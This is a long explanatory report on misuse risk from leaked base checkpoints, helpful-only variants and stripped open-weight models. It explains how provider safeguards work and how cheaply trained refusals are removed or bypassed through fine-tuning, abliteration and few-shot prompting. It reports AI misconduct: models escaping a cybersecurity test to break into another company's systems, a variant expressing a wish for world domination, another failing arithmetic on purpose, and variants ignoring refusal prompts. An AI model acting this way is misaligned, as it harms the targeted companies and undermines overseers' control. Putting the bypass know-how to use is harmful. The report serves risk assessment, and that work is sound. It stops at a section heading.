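# Misuse risk from leaked base checkpoints and AI models kept without safeguards

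## How a model gets its protections, and which versions lack them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing which fragment of a word is likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model, train it further and change what it will do.

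Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep several versions of each model. They train the version they sell to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and they run it behind filters meant to catch what it fails to refuse. The other versions stay inside the company or go to a few outside testers. Some of these have had no refusal training, some have been trained to comply with every request, and some are the finished product with its filters off. Someone could steal or misuse one of these versions, or it could do damage on its own during a test.

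### From raw text to a finished model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text, using an enormous body of text. A base checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during or after pretraining, before anyone has trained it to follow or refuse instructions. It continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because web pages contain both.

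Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next fragment of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their base model, OpenAI's GPT-3, could answer questions about code, but only with careful prompting.

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues post-trained GPT-3 in three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing answers to another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The language model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and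 training adjusted the language model's weights to favor answers that scored well. Contractors preferred the result to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a post-trained version less than a hundredth as large to that original GPT-3.

Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses it to make its models reason at length before they answer, and trains its coding models on software engineering and research tasks. So a base checkpoint of a recent model lacks both the training in how to behave and the training in reasoning and tool use that makes the finished model good at long technical work.

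Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its flagship model, describes training on examples drawn from real use and from invented threat scenarios. OpenAI also trained the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, and taught it a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on for accounts that look risky.

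When safety training comes last, the model just before it is complete but unprotected. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that developers may instead train for several goals at once, including refusal. Training then does not produce a complete but unprotected model along the way, and a developer who wants a capable model that never refuses has to make one deliberately. A thief might therefore find base checkpoints and half-trained copies in a company's storage, but no finished model without refusals unless the company had built one.

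### What the weights contain and what the servers add

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, but developers also rely on protections that are separate software. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rulebook for how its models should behave, acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot remove every risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for a November 2025 coding model, divides protections into "model-level" ones, such as safety training, and "product-level" ones, such as a sandbox that confines the model and settings that limit its network access.

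Outside the weights, protection against misuse comes mainly from the provider's classifiers, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. OpenAI uses several of these safeguards for Astra. In higher-risk uses, activation classifiers examine the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it writes. If the numbers resemble a pattern that precedes harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check confirms or dismisses the suspicion. A fast topical classifier also scans every conversation for biological, chemical or cyber content and passes what it flags to a slower second model, the "safety reasoner". This model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it is too dangerous. Accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems may get a stricter configuration or lose access. Vetted researchers can apply for a looser configuration.

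In June 2026, Anthropic described classifiers that detect cyber requests to Fable 5, one of its strongest models, and hand them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher than both on skills such as exploit development. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the gap between them comes from the classifiers. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later editions.

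Some of a model's protection can come from its system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before each conversation. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), adding a refusal policy to this prompt made the model refuse far more harmful requests. The ability to apply the policy is in the weights, but the policy itself is text that anyone running a copy of the model can leave out.

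The weights file includes none of the server software. Bowen and colleagues warn that a thief who obtains weights saved before any safety measures were applied bypasses every safeguard the company has deployed. A thief who obtains the released model's weights still faces its trained refusals, but can remove them with further training.

Versions that never reach the public are protected differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once employees use a model, and defences against misuse at release. A Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, adds that OpenAI now trains models without live internet access, while models used by staff can reach the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour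 and on monitoring.

### The versions at issue

A mid-training snapshot is a copy saved partway through post-training. It follows instructions to some degree and may refuse some things. Such snapshots are routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests on several of them, and a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a check of 1,000 test transcripts from two partially trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only version.

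A helpful-only variant is a model post-trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) describe these variants as widely used inside leading AI companies, which compare them with safety-trained models to find failures. In practice, the label is used more loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training", which implies that some remained. Bowen and colleagues had already complained that Anthropic's earlier term, "low-refusal", left unclear how often the model still refused.

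A reduced-safeguard configuration is a model run with some protections turned off or weakened. Its weights may be the same as the released product's. Testers ask for it because filters would otherwise hide what the model can do. Before Astra's release, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested an ordinary checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two safeguarded configurations. Production classifiers were off for the capability tests.

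The last version is the stripped model, an open-weight model whose refusals someone other than the developer has removed. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the model's weights for download. Jinx is a stripped model, although Zhao and Dong call it helpful-only. Removing refusals exposes what *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, calls the safety gap, which is the difference between what a model refuses to do and what it can do.

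| Version | Protections it lacks | What remains if someone copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | None | Trained refusals, until the holder trains them away |
| Finished model, reduced-safeguard configuration | Some or all classifiers and other provider-side safeguards | The same trained refusals as in the released model |
| Mid-training snapshot | Part of its safety training; the safeguards of the public service | Whatever refusals it had learned by then |
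| Helpful-only variant | Trained refusals, wholly or nearly; often the classifiers too | Little or nothing |
| Base checkpoint | All safety training; the safeguards of the public service | Nothing, though it follows instructions poorly |
| Stripped open-weight model | Trained refusals; any provider-side safeguards, unless a host adds its own | Nothing, and the weights are already public |

### Stolen weights, stolen access

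In a weight leak, copies of the model's weights leave the owner's control. Nobody can recall them, as Meta found in 2023 when its LLaMA models spread beyond the researchers it had approved. In an access breach, someone uses a model without authorisation, but the model still runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, so the owner can end the breach by revoking a key or shutting down a server.

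Access breaches are common and fairly crude. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It logged more than 127,000 outside requests, mostly from people looking for models to use or trying stolen keys. One group sent it the full instructions for an automated attack tool. Such groups use a stranger's account to stay anonymous, leave the victim with the bill and avoid a provider's bans. But the models they reach still have their safety training, and this group had added a jailbreak to get commercial models to cooperate. It would hardly have needed one with a helpful-only variant.

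One intrusion can create a risk of both kinds of loss. Hackers who entered customer accounts at the hosting firm Fireworks AI also reached some partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

A base checkpoint has almost no defence except the security around its file, which exists from the first save of the training run. That may be why Anthropic moved its security work ahead of training. In December 2026, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better.

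### Misuse, and harm nobody asked for

These versions can cause harm even without a thief or a dishonest customer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes malicious people using the model from the model taking unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same distinction between a model that obediently helps a criminal and one that breaks rules while trying to be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke rules in this second way when they escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

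Misuse and unprompted harm call for different defences. Refusals and misuse classifiers deal with bad requests. To prevent unprompted harm, developers train the model to stay within its instructions, confine it during tests and monitor what it does. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra reads the model's written reasoning alongside its actions and can halt a task, but it runs in parallel with the work, and OpenAI accepts that a harmful action may happen before the monitor intervenes. The version that is ideal for a criminal is therefore not necessarily the one most likely to cause harm unprompted, and evidence about one danger is of little use in judging the other.

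### One request, four versions

Suppose someone asks for detailed technical help with one step in making a biological weapon.

The released model will probably refuse a harmful request. If clever wording gets past the refusal, the classifiers may still block the answer, and repeated attempts put the account at risk. OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting through because it expects an attacker to need tailored help over many steps. Still, SecureBio found that Astra's safeguarded configuration refused only 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, while allowing 95.3% of harmless ones. In OpenAI's own test, Astra with only its trained refusals gave safe responses to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts. Most of the difference is probably because SecureBio wrote its own questions, and some of the answers that got through may have been of little use.

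With the classifiers off, a model's only protection is its trained refusals, and their strength varies a great deal between models. OpenAI tested these refusals alone, using prompts that attacker programs had written to defeat its earlier models. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Sol's figure exaggerates its weakness in daily use, because ordinary users do not write such prompts, though a determined attacker might. Newer models also do not always refuse more. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any Anthropic evaluated.

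The helpful-only variant attempts the task, so only its ability limits it. Anthropic saw this with a different harmful task, a simulated influence campaign. The finished Claude Opus 5 refused, while the helpful-only version went ahead but, Anthropic reports, remained well below the skill needed to run the operation by itself. A system prompt telling such a variant to refuse harmful requests may not work. In tests described in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, most helpful-only models kept assisting despite such a prompt, though they could obey other system prompts.

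The base checkpoint has not been trained to refuse requests. It may continue a request with something resembling a textbook, or with a forum argument about whether anyone should answer. The public's protection here is that the model is awkward to use, and someone who has the weights can make it less awkward with their own instruction training.

### More hazardous than what, and for whom?

How dangerous a version that answers every question is depends on who uses it. The useful measure is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. CSIS considers the risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has, and expects that risk to differ for a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state. A novice may gain a great deal of knowledge and still have no laboratory, while a state programme that has one may need only one missing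 piece of advice.

The risk depends as much on the attacker's alternatives as on the attacker. Someone who cannot get a stolen model can still search the internet, try to jailbreak a released model or download one with its safeguards removed. The extra hazard of a leaked or safeguard-free model is the expected harm it adds beyond the best of those alternatives. A leaked checkpoint weaker than the models already free to download would add almost no harm, while a helpful-only copy of the strongest model could add a lot.

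## What a base checkpoint can do before safety training

A base checkpoint continues a harmful request as it would any other text. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that base models of that time tended to repeat a plain question, invent more questions, add background on the topic, or answer in a way that people would not want. Sometimes they just answered "I don't know".

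A base checkpoint neither reliably obeys nor reliably refuses harmful requests, and its response depends heavily on the text around the question. Researchers tested the largest base version of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, and scored its answers from 1 to 5 on how fully they did what a malicious user had asked. Answers to a bare question scored 3.55. With the same weights, placing examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before the question raised the score to 4.22. A fixed prompt from earlier work, written to make a base model act like a well-behaved assistant, lowered it to 1.22, which means that nearly every answer refused or strayed from the subject.

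### The argument that it is dangerous anyway

The argument for guarding a base checkpoint as closely as a finished model is that someone who steals one could, with a few days' work, turn it into a model with the released model's knowledge and none of its refusals. This assumes that a model acquires its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, during pretraining, that it learns to refuse only afterward, and that a little instruction training is enough to make the knowledge usable.

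The claim about knowledge is well supported. But some base checkpoints do refuse requests, and how much training a thief needs to do depends on what they want the model to do.

### Where the knowledge comes from

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise held at MIT in 2023 that bears on the claim about knowledge, although nobody in it used a base checkpoint in the sense meant here. The exercise compared two versions of Llama 2. The one labelled "Base" was Meta's chat version, which included safety training. The other, labelled "Spicy", was a version that outside developers had tuned to answer everything.

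The seventeen participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They played a bioterrorist who states his intentions openly, and tried to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because immunity to its modern descendants is widespread, and they estimated a roughly 95% chance that it would fail to spread. Participants questioned both models and could also search the web.

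The safety-trained model almost always refused openly malicious requests. Spicy nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more useful than the safety-trained model. After one to three hours nobody had a complete plan, although one person came very close, and several had learned that the project was feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. Both models invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. According to the researchers' own tests, a user who could spot the errors could get through the easiest route with Spicy in half an hour.

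The researchers had spent about $20 training Spicy further on virology papers, which did not appreciably improve its accuracy. They also reported that the safety-trained model could give the same information to someone who jailbroke it. So Llama 2 had the knowledge before anyone tuned it to comply, and Meta's safety training had not removed it.

The exercise is weaker as evidence of danger. Every participant had the web and both models, so there was no web-only group to show how much Spicy added to an ordinary search. It also doesn't show whether Llama 2 learned its biology in pretraining or in Meta's post-training. Pretraining is the more likely source because almost all of a model's training text is used at that stage, and developers who filter dangerous material out of that text rely on the same assumption.

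### Refusals that nobody trained

Base models can refuse harmful requests before anyone trains them to. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) sent 100 harmful requests to three small base models and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to some degree.

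Readers of the post objected that modern pretraining data includes chatbot conversations that people have posted online, and that some developers filter out unsafe material or add text written by other models. Such data may expose a model to thousands of refusals before its safety training begins, which could well explain the refusals from two of the three models. It explains the third, Meta's first LLaMA, less well, because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out, and the model still refused about half the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations typical of its chat version. One commenter thought the prompt format was part of the reason. The researchers had labelled the speaker who answers as an "assistant", and assistants in ordinary writing often decline harmful instructions.

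Refusal rates also vary with the wording of the prompt. In a follow-up test below the post, an older research model called Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. With an introduction describing a polite and helpful assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were claims that it did not understand or could not help. Kissane and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, and their scoring only looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A thief can choose the prompt, and so has little reason to worry about refusals that depend on its wording.

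*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* trained open-source base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths transcripts. The models then followed instructions on other topics too, but some of them often refused harmful requests. The transcripts contained no examples of refusing, so the tendency was already in the base models and emerged once they had learned to behave like assistants. This is the best evidence against the simple view that a base checkpoint has all the knowledge and no restraint. Someone who fine-tuned a stolen checkpoint on ordinary, harmless data might end up with a model that refused some of the harmful requests they wanted it to carry out.

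The refusals a base checkpoint learns from its training data are probably not much of a barrier. Llama 2's chat version had far more thorough refusals, and the developers of Spicy removed them by fine-tuning for about $200. Further training may also weaken a base checkpoint's refusals by accident. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model's conduct before post-training by adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Neither set of documents made a detectable difference on agent tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps, because the effect of further reinforcement learning outweighed theirs. OpenAI was studying good conduct in general, not just refusal, so the parallel is loose. But a thief who wants a skilled agent needs to do a lot of reinforcement learning, and the checkpoint's tendency to refuse may not survive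 it.

### Getting usable answers

Wang and colleagues set out to disprove the idea that a base model is safe because it is bad at following instructions. They tested five base models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on 240 harmful questions in eight categories, including fraud, malware, hate speech and physical harm. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

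The base models averaged between 2.24 and 3.13 when given only the question, and between 3.80 and 4.30 when the prompt included worked examples. Chat versions of the same models that had been retrained on harmful data scored between 2.96 and 3.93. So for this kind of question, prompting a base model with worked examples, which requires no training, was at least as effective as retraining a chat model on harmful data.

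However, the averages make every method look more effective than it is. The prompt that made the largest Llama 2 refuse or change the subject still averaged 3.29, higher than the bare question, because a clear and accurate refusal scores well on clarity and accuracy. The separate ratings are more informative. Worked examples raised that model's rating for detail from 2.02 to 3.30, about twice the gain in obedience, but 3.30 is still a middling score.

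Another reason to doubt that the ratings measure danger is that the smallest Llama 2 scored 4.30 with worked examples, while the largest, with ten times as many weights, scored 4.20. A larger model knows more, so it should have scored higher if the test had demanded real expertise. Any of these models could probably answer most of the questions, and the scores probably reflect how well each model presented its answers. None of the eight categories covered biological weapons, and GPT-4 judged the answers without anyone testing them. The experiment shows that poor instruction-following is no protection against someone with patience and a few examples, but it provides little evidence of how much harm a person could do with the results.

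### What post-training adds

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek measured how much post-training can add to a model's reasoning. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base checkpoint with 671 billion weights, and applied only reinforcement learning, with no example solutions. The model attempted each problem in maths, coding or logic many times, a program checked the final answers, and training strengthened the patterns behind the correct ones. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

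DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. The company then built a finished product, R1, from the same base, using written examples as well as reinforcement learning. R1's training also covered helpfulness and safety.

| Test | What it measures | R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | R1 (full post-training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Recall of short facts | 30.3% | 30.1% |
| MMLU | Exam knowledge across many subjects | 88.8% | 90.8% |
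| AIME 2024 | Competition maths | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 12.2% | 53.3% |

Full post-training left factual recall almost unchanged. R1-Zero's post-training used only problems with checkable answers, which teach few obscure facts, so its knowledge must have come almost entirely from pretraining. This largely settles the doubt about Llama 2's biology. R1-Zero and the fully post-trained model differ most in instruction-following and practical code editing.

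According to DeepSeek, the base model could already produce plausible maths solutions some of the time because its training data included a great deal of worked reasoning, some of it from web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning made the good solutions more frequent, so even the jump in maths does not mean that it taught the model maths from scratch.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) provides similar evidence for agent work. It paired ten base checkpoints with the finished models their developers made from them, and looked for measurements on the base that would predict the finished score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, the best rank correlation it reports is 0.964, where 1 would mean that the bases and the finished models ranked in the same order. So a strong base tends to become a strong agent. But companies that are good at pretraining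 are probably good at post-training too, and a rank correlation does not measure the size of the gap between a base and its finished model.

The capability gap between a base model and its post-trained version is hard to measure, because a base model can fail a test simply by answering in the wrong form. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), one small base model got 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where random guessing would get 25%. Comparing such a score with a post-trained model's would exaggerate how much capability post-training adds.

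Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, found a way around most of this problem. They presented each task as a partly written log of an agent at work and let the base model continue it. An instruction-tuned model had written the opening steps, which never contained the solution. The test software gave the base model a single hint if it got stuck repeating itself or gave up before editing anything. Without any further training, six open-weight base models fixed between 4% and 39% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified per attempt, depending on the model and the software around it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, they completed between 12.5% and 26.7%.

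These scores are high for models that nobody had trained to act as agents, but well below those of a good finished model. *Before They Can Solve* reports that one such model, Hy3, scored 78.0% and 63.3% on the same two tests. Hy3 was not among the six base models, so the gap reflects both post-training and other differences between the models.

The base models were less reliable than their average scores suggest. Qwen3.5-35B, one of the strongest, solved 309 of the 500 bugs at least once in eight attempts, but only 69 in all eight. Occasional success may be enough for a task that a person can retry in private, such as looking for a flaw in a copy of some software, but each failed attempt to break into a live network gives the defenders a chance to notice.

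Qin and colleagues also tracked one of their own models through pretraining. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.15% to 27.30% during a single stage, when the team began training on longer documents and on records resembling agents at work, and it ended at 30.65%. The team made both changes at once, so either could have caused the rise. Either way, some of the skill that developers used to add in post-training is now present in a base checkpoint, and a thief who took this model late in pretraining would have got an agent that scored about three times as high as one taken after two stages.

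### The price of finishing a stolen checkpoint

Someone who steals a base checkpoint avoids the largest expense, which is the initial training. Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train Llama 2, a 2023 model, from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million. Spicy cost only $200 to make, but that figure is a poor guide to the work remaining on a base checkpoint, because Spicy's makers started with a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The thief would have to do that training too.

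The cheaper method is to train the base model to imitate examples of good work. *No Second Run* (2026) tested a base model with about 30 billion weights after a light round of this training, without any reinforcement learning. The model's developers describe the result as competitive with fully post-trained models from other companies on a harder version of SWE-bench and on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, though they caution that the comparison was not like-for-like. The training covered 6.33 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Only about 3 billion of the model's weights are active for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb the training took around 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. A single modern data-centre chip running at a fifth of its rated speed could do that in about a week.

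Other models can also write the training examples, so these are not scarce. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used about 430,000 records of agents doing software work, web searches and office tasks, most of them generated by an existing model, GLM-5.2. The quality of the resulting agent is less certain. The OpenSWE project reports training a Qwen 2.5 base model with 32 billion weights to fix 62.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) tried to reproduce this result and measured 44.0%. It used only 100 of the 500 bugs, and its test software may not have matched OpenSWE's, so neither number is clearly wrong. By either measurement, a group other than the original developer had turned an ordinary base model into a working agent.

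Reinforcement learning costs more. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 attempted answers in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Even at the maximum length, these would have totaled roughly 210 billion tokens, less than 1.5% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain the base model. The share of the cost would be higher, since generating answers uses hardware less efficiently than processing existing text, but it would still be a small part of what DeepSeek had already spent. In early 2025, DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to check. Developers now do much more, so matching one of today's finished agents would cost a thief considerably more than matching R1.

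Size is a separate obstacle. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights fill 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in the eight-chip server that Gopal and colleagues used for their price estimate. Ordinary training takes several times as much memory as holding the weights. A thief with a frontier checkpoint would need a cluster of such servers, and would have to own them or rent them without attracting attention.

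An amateur can buy some of the expertise needed to train a model by paying for an AI agent. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 took a base model with 4 billion weights and post-trained it for a basic programming test by itself. The score rose from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours, for $4.62 in Claude fees, excluding hardware. The initial 0% was probably due largely to the format of the model's answers. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested agents on a wider range of jobs, from pretraining through to post-training. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.968 on the benchmark's overall index for about $85 in fees. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which a thief could run without any provider watching, scored 0.697 for about $4. An amateur could therefore get quite far with a small model, but neither benchmark gives much reason to think that an agent could keep a long training run stable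 on a very large model for someone who did not know how.

### Dangerous knowledge and long tasks

Where a would-be attacker lacks knowledge, such as how to carry out a difficult step in making a pathogen, a base checkpoint of a frontier model is probably nearly as useful as a helpful-only version of the same model. The facts are in the weights, and a prompt or a small amount of instruction training brings them out. Refusals left over from pretraining would be a minor obstacle. The base checkpoint's main disadvantage would be weaker judgement, since a finished model is better at working through a problem and sticking to what the user asked. Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's would restore some of this judgement in general, but it would be hard to apply to laboratory advice because no program can check whether a protocol works. DeepSeek says that tasks without a reliable checker remain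 an open problem for its method. The evidence for these conclusions is indirect. Wang and colleagues did not ask about biology, the participants at MIT never used a base checkpoint, and the models in both experiments were far weaker than current ones.

On long agent tasks such as hacking, however, an unfinished base model is much less dangerous than the finished model, because it loses track, repeats itself and rarely succeeds consistently. But training works best on these tasks, because a computer can check whether an exploit ran. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group with its own hardware could add most of the missing skill, given a few months and competent staff. A small gang probably couldn't, and would do better to download a finished open-weight model and have its refusals removed. If it did manage light finishing, the hacking result in *No Second Run* suggests that its model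 would be about as capable as some that are already public.

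## Models trained not to refuse: how they are made, used and how they behave

A thief would have much less work to do with a stolen helpful-only variant than with a stolen base checkpoint, because the developer has already trained the variant to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Companies build these variants to find out what their models could do if misused. Recent tests suggest that many of them are stranger and less dependable than the name "helpful-only" implies.

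### Two ways to make one

A developer can keep refusals out of post-training from the start, or take a finished model and train the refusals away.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, its main model of 2024. The company filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of its post-training data and trained the model on the rest. It then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model that favoured answering every query, including queries that break OpenAI's own rules, such as requests for cruel insults or instructions for self-harm.

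Leaving refusals out of the post-training data may not be enough to stop a model from refusing. OpenAI also trained a version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, without safety data. It still refused in some domains, though it was often easier to jailbreak there than the released o3-mini. Base models can learn refusals from their pretraining text, so a variant can probably refuse even if its post-training contained no refusals.

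*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes how researchers trained refusals out of three finished models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series. They trained each model on compliant answers to harmful requests and mixed in maths problems to preserve its general abilities. Anthropic has not published how it makes its own helpful-only models. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes them only as versions without harmlessness training, which could mean that Anthropic skips that training or that it trains refusals out afterwards.

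Outsiders can do the same to any open-weight model. Zhao and Dong made Jinx versions of ten models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, using what they call a relatively simple recipe. They sent each version 100 harmful requests, and none refused more than 3%. The original Qwen3-32B refused 89%, while its Jinx version refused none.

That model also lost some ability. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 66.9% to 62.6%, and its maths score from 87.1% to 80.1%. The smaller Qwen3-8B lost nearly 12 points in maths, more than the "minor degradation" Zhao and Dong report, though the maths test had only 64 problems. The safety test counted refusals and did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

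### Why companies keep them

In a capability test, a refusal looks the same as inability. A model that declines to plan the production of a virus scores zero even if it could have done so. A company that relied on that score might release the model with weak safeguards, and the first person to get past its refusals would discover that it was capable of the task.

Anthropic came across this problem in testing Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It compared successive snapshots of the model on about 200 tests of dangerous abilities and found eight on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. On three of these, all concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later snapshots scored badly because they refused so often, while a helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly. Without the helpful-only snapshot, the model would have seemed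 to lose dangerous skills during training.

Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4.6, several safety-trained ones and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company based its assessment on the highest score any of them reached. Tests with human participants take much longer, and the company ran those on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. Automated tests suggested that this version was about as capable as the released model.

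Claude Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's strongest model when it came out in September 2026. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot to get several of the scores in tests where refusals would have interfered. These were the automated tests on known biological weapons, the uplift trials, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic ran its automated tests on novel biological weapons with the final version.

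Anthropic also had a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 run a simulated influence campaign. It scored within the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test no longer seemed hard enough to distinguish between strong models.

Some of these variants go to outside testers. Anthropic gives external evaluators models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's Astra included a helpful-only checkpoint. A tester may need only remote access, which keeps the weights on the company's servers, but each such arrangement adds an account that an intruder could target.

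Companies have reasons other than capability testing to keep these variants. A safety-trained model might resist helping to train a new model with different values, according to *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, so a helpful-only one may suit sensitive AI research better. Zhao and Dong suggest using such models to write harmful examples for training misuse classifiers.

### Odd behaviour in five existing variants

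*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, published in 2026, is the most direct study of how these models behave. It came out of two research training programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The researchers had access to three of Anthropic's internal variants, and also tested the Jinx version of Qwen3-32B and an "abliterated" Qwen3.5 model, whose weights had been edited directly to suppress refusals.

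One aim of the study was to test for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Earlier researchers had found this effect in a model they trained to write insecure code. Training a model to help with harmful requests might have the same effect, so the study asked each variant eight open-ended questions from that earlier work.

Other tests covered ordinary compliance and consistency. The researchers sent the model harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set, then asked what it thought of its own answers. They also posed as users with delusions, asked about subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and added system prompts telling the model to refuse harmful requests.

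| Variant | Malicious or otherwise misaligned answers | Refusals of harmful requests | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinx 32B | Often, some of them extreme | Few | Disowned its harmful answers; endorsed delusions; often took Beijing's line |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5 | Some | Few | Endorsed delusions; often took Beijing's line |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional and mild | Few | Endorsed delusions |
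| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None noted | Often | Disowned its harmful answers |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | None noted | Sometimes | Endorsed delusions; failed arithmetic on purpose |

Jinx behaved by far the worst. It recommended crimes and dangerous acts to users, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally invented a system instruction to ignore human laws and values. The Sonnet 4 variant mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers think this wish is natural for a model to learn from training against refusals, and that it could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

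When a user questioned Jinx or the Sonnet 4.5 variant after a harmful answer, the model often called that answer inappropriate, which suggests that the training had not changed it deeply. Jinx also still refused some questions about China, although it refused none of Zhao and Dong's 100 harmful requests.

Most of the variants also didn't follow system prompts telling them to refuse, so a company can't rely on such a prompt to make the model safe for its staff to use.

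### Failing a test on purpose

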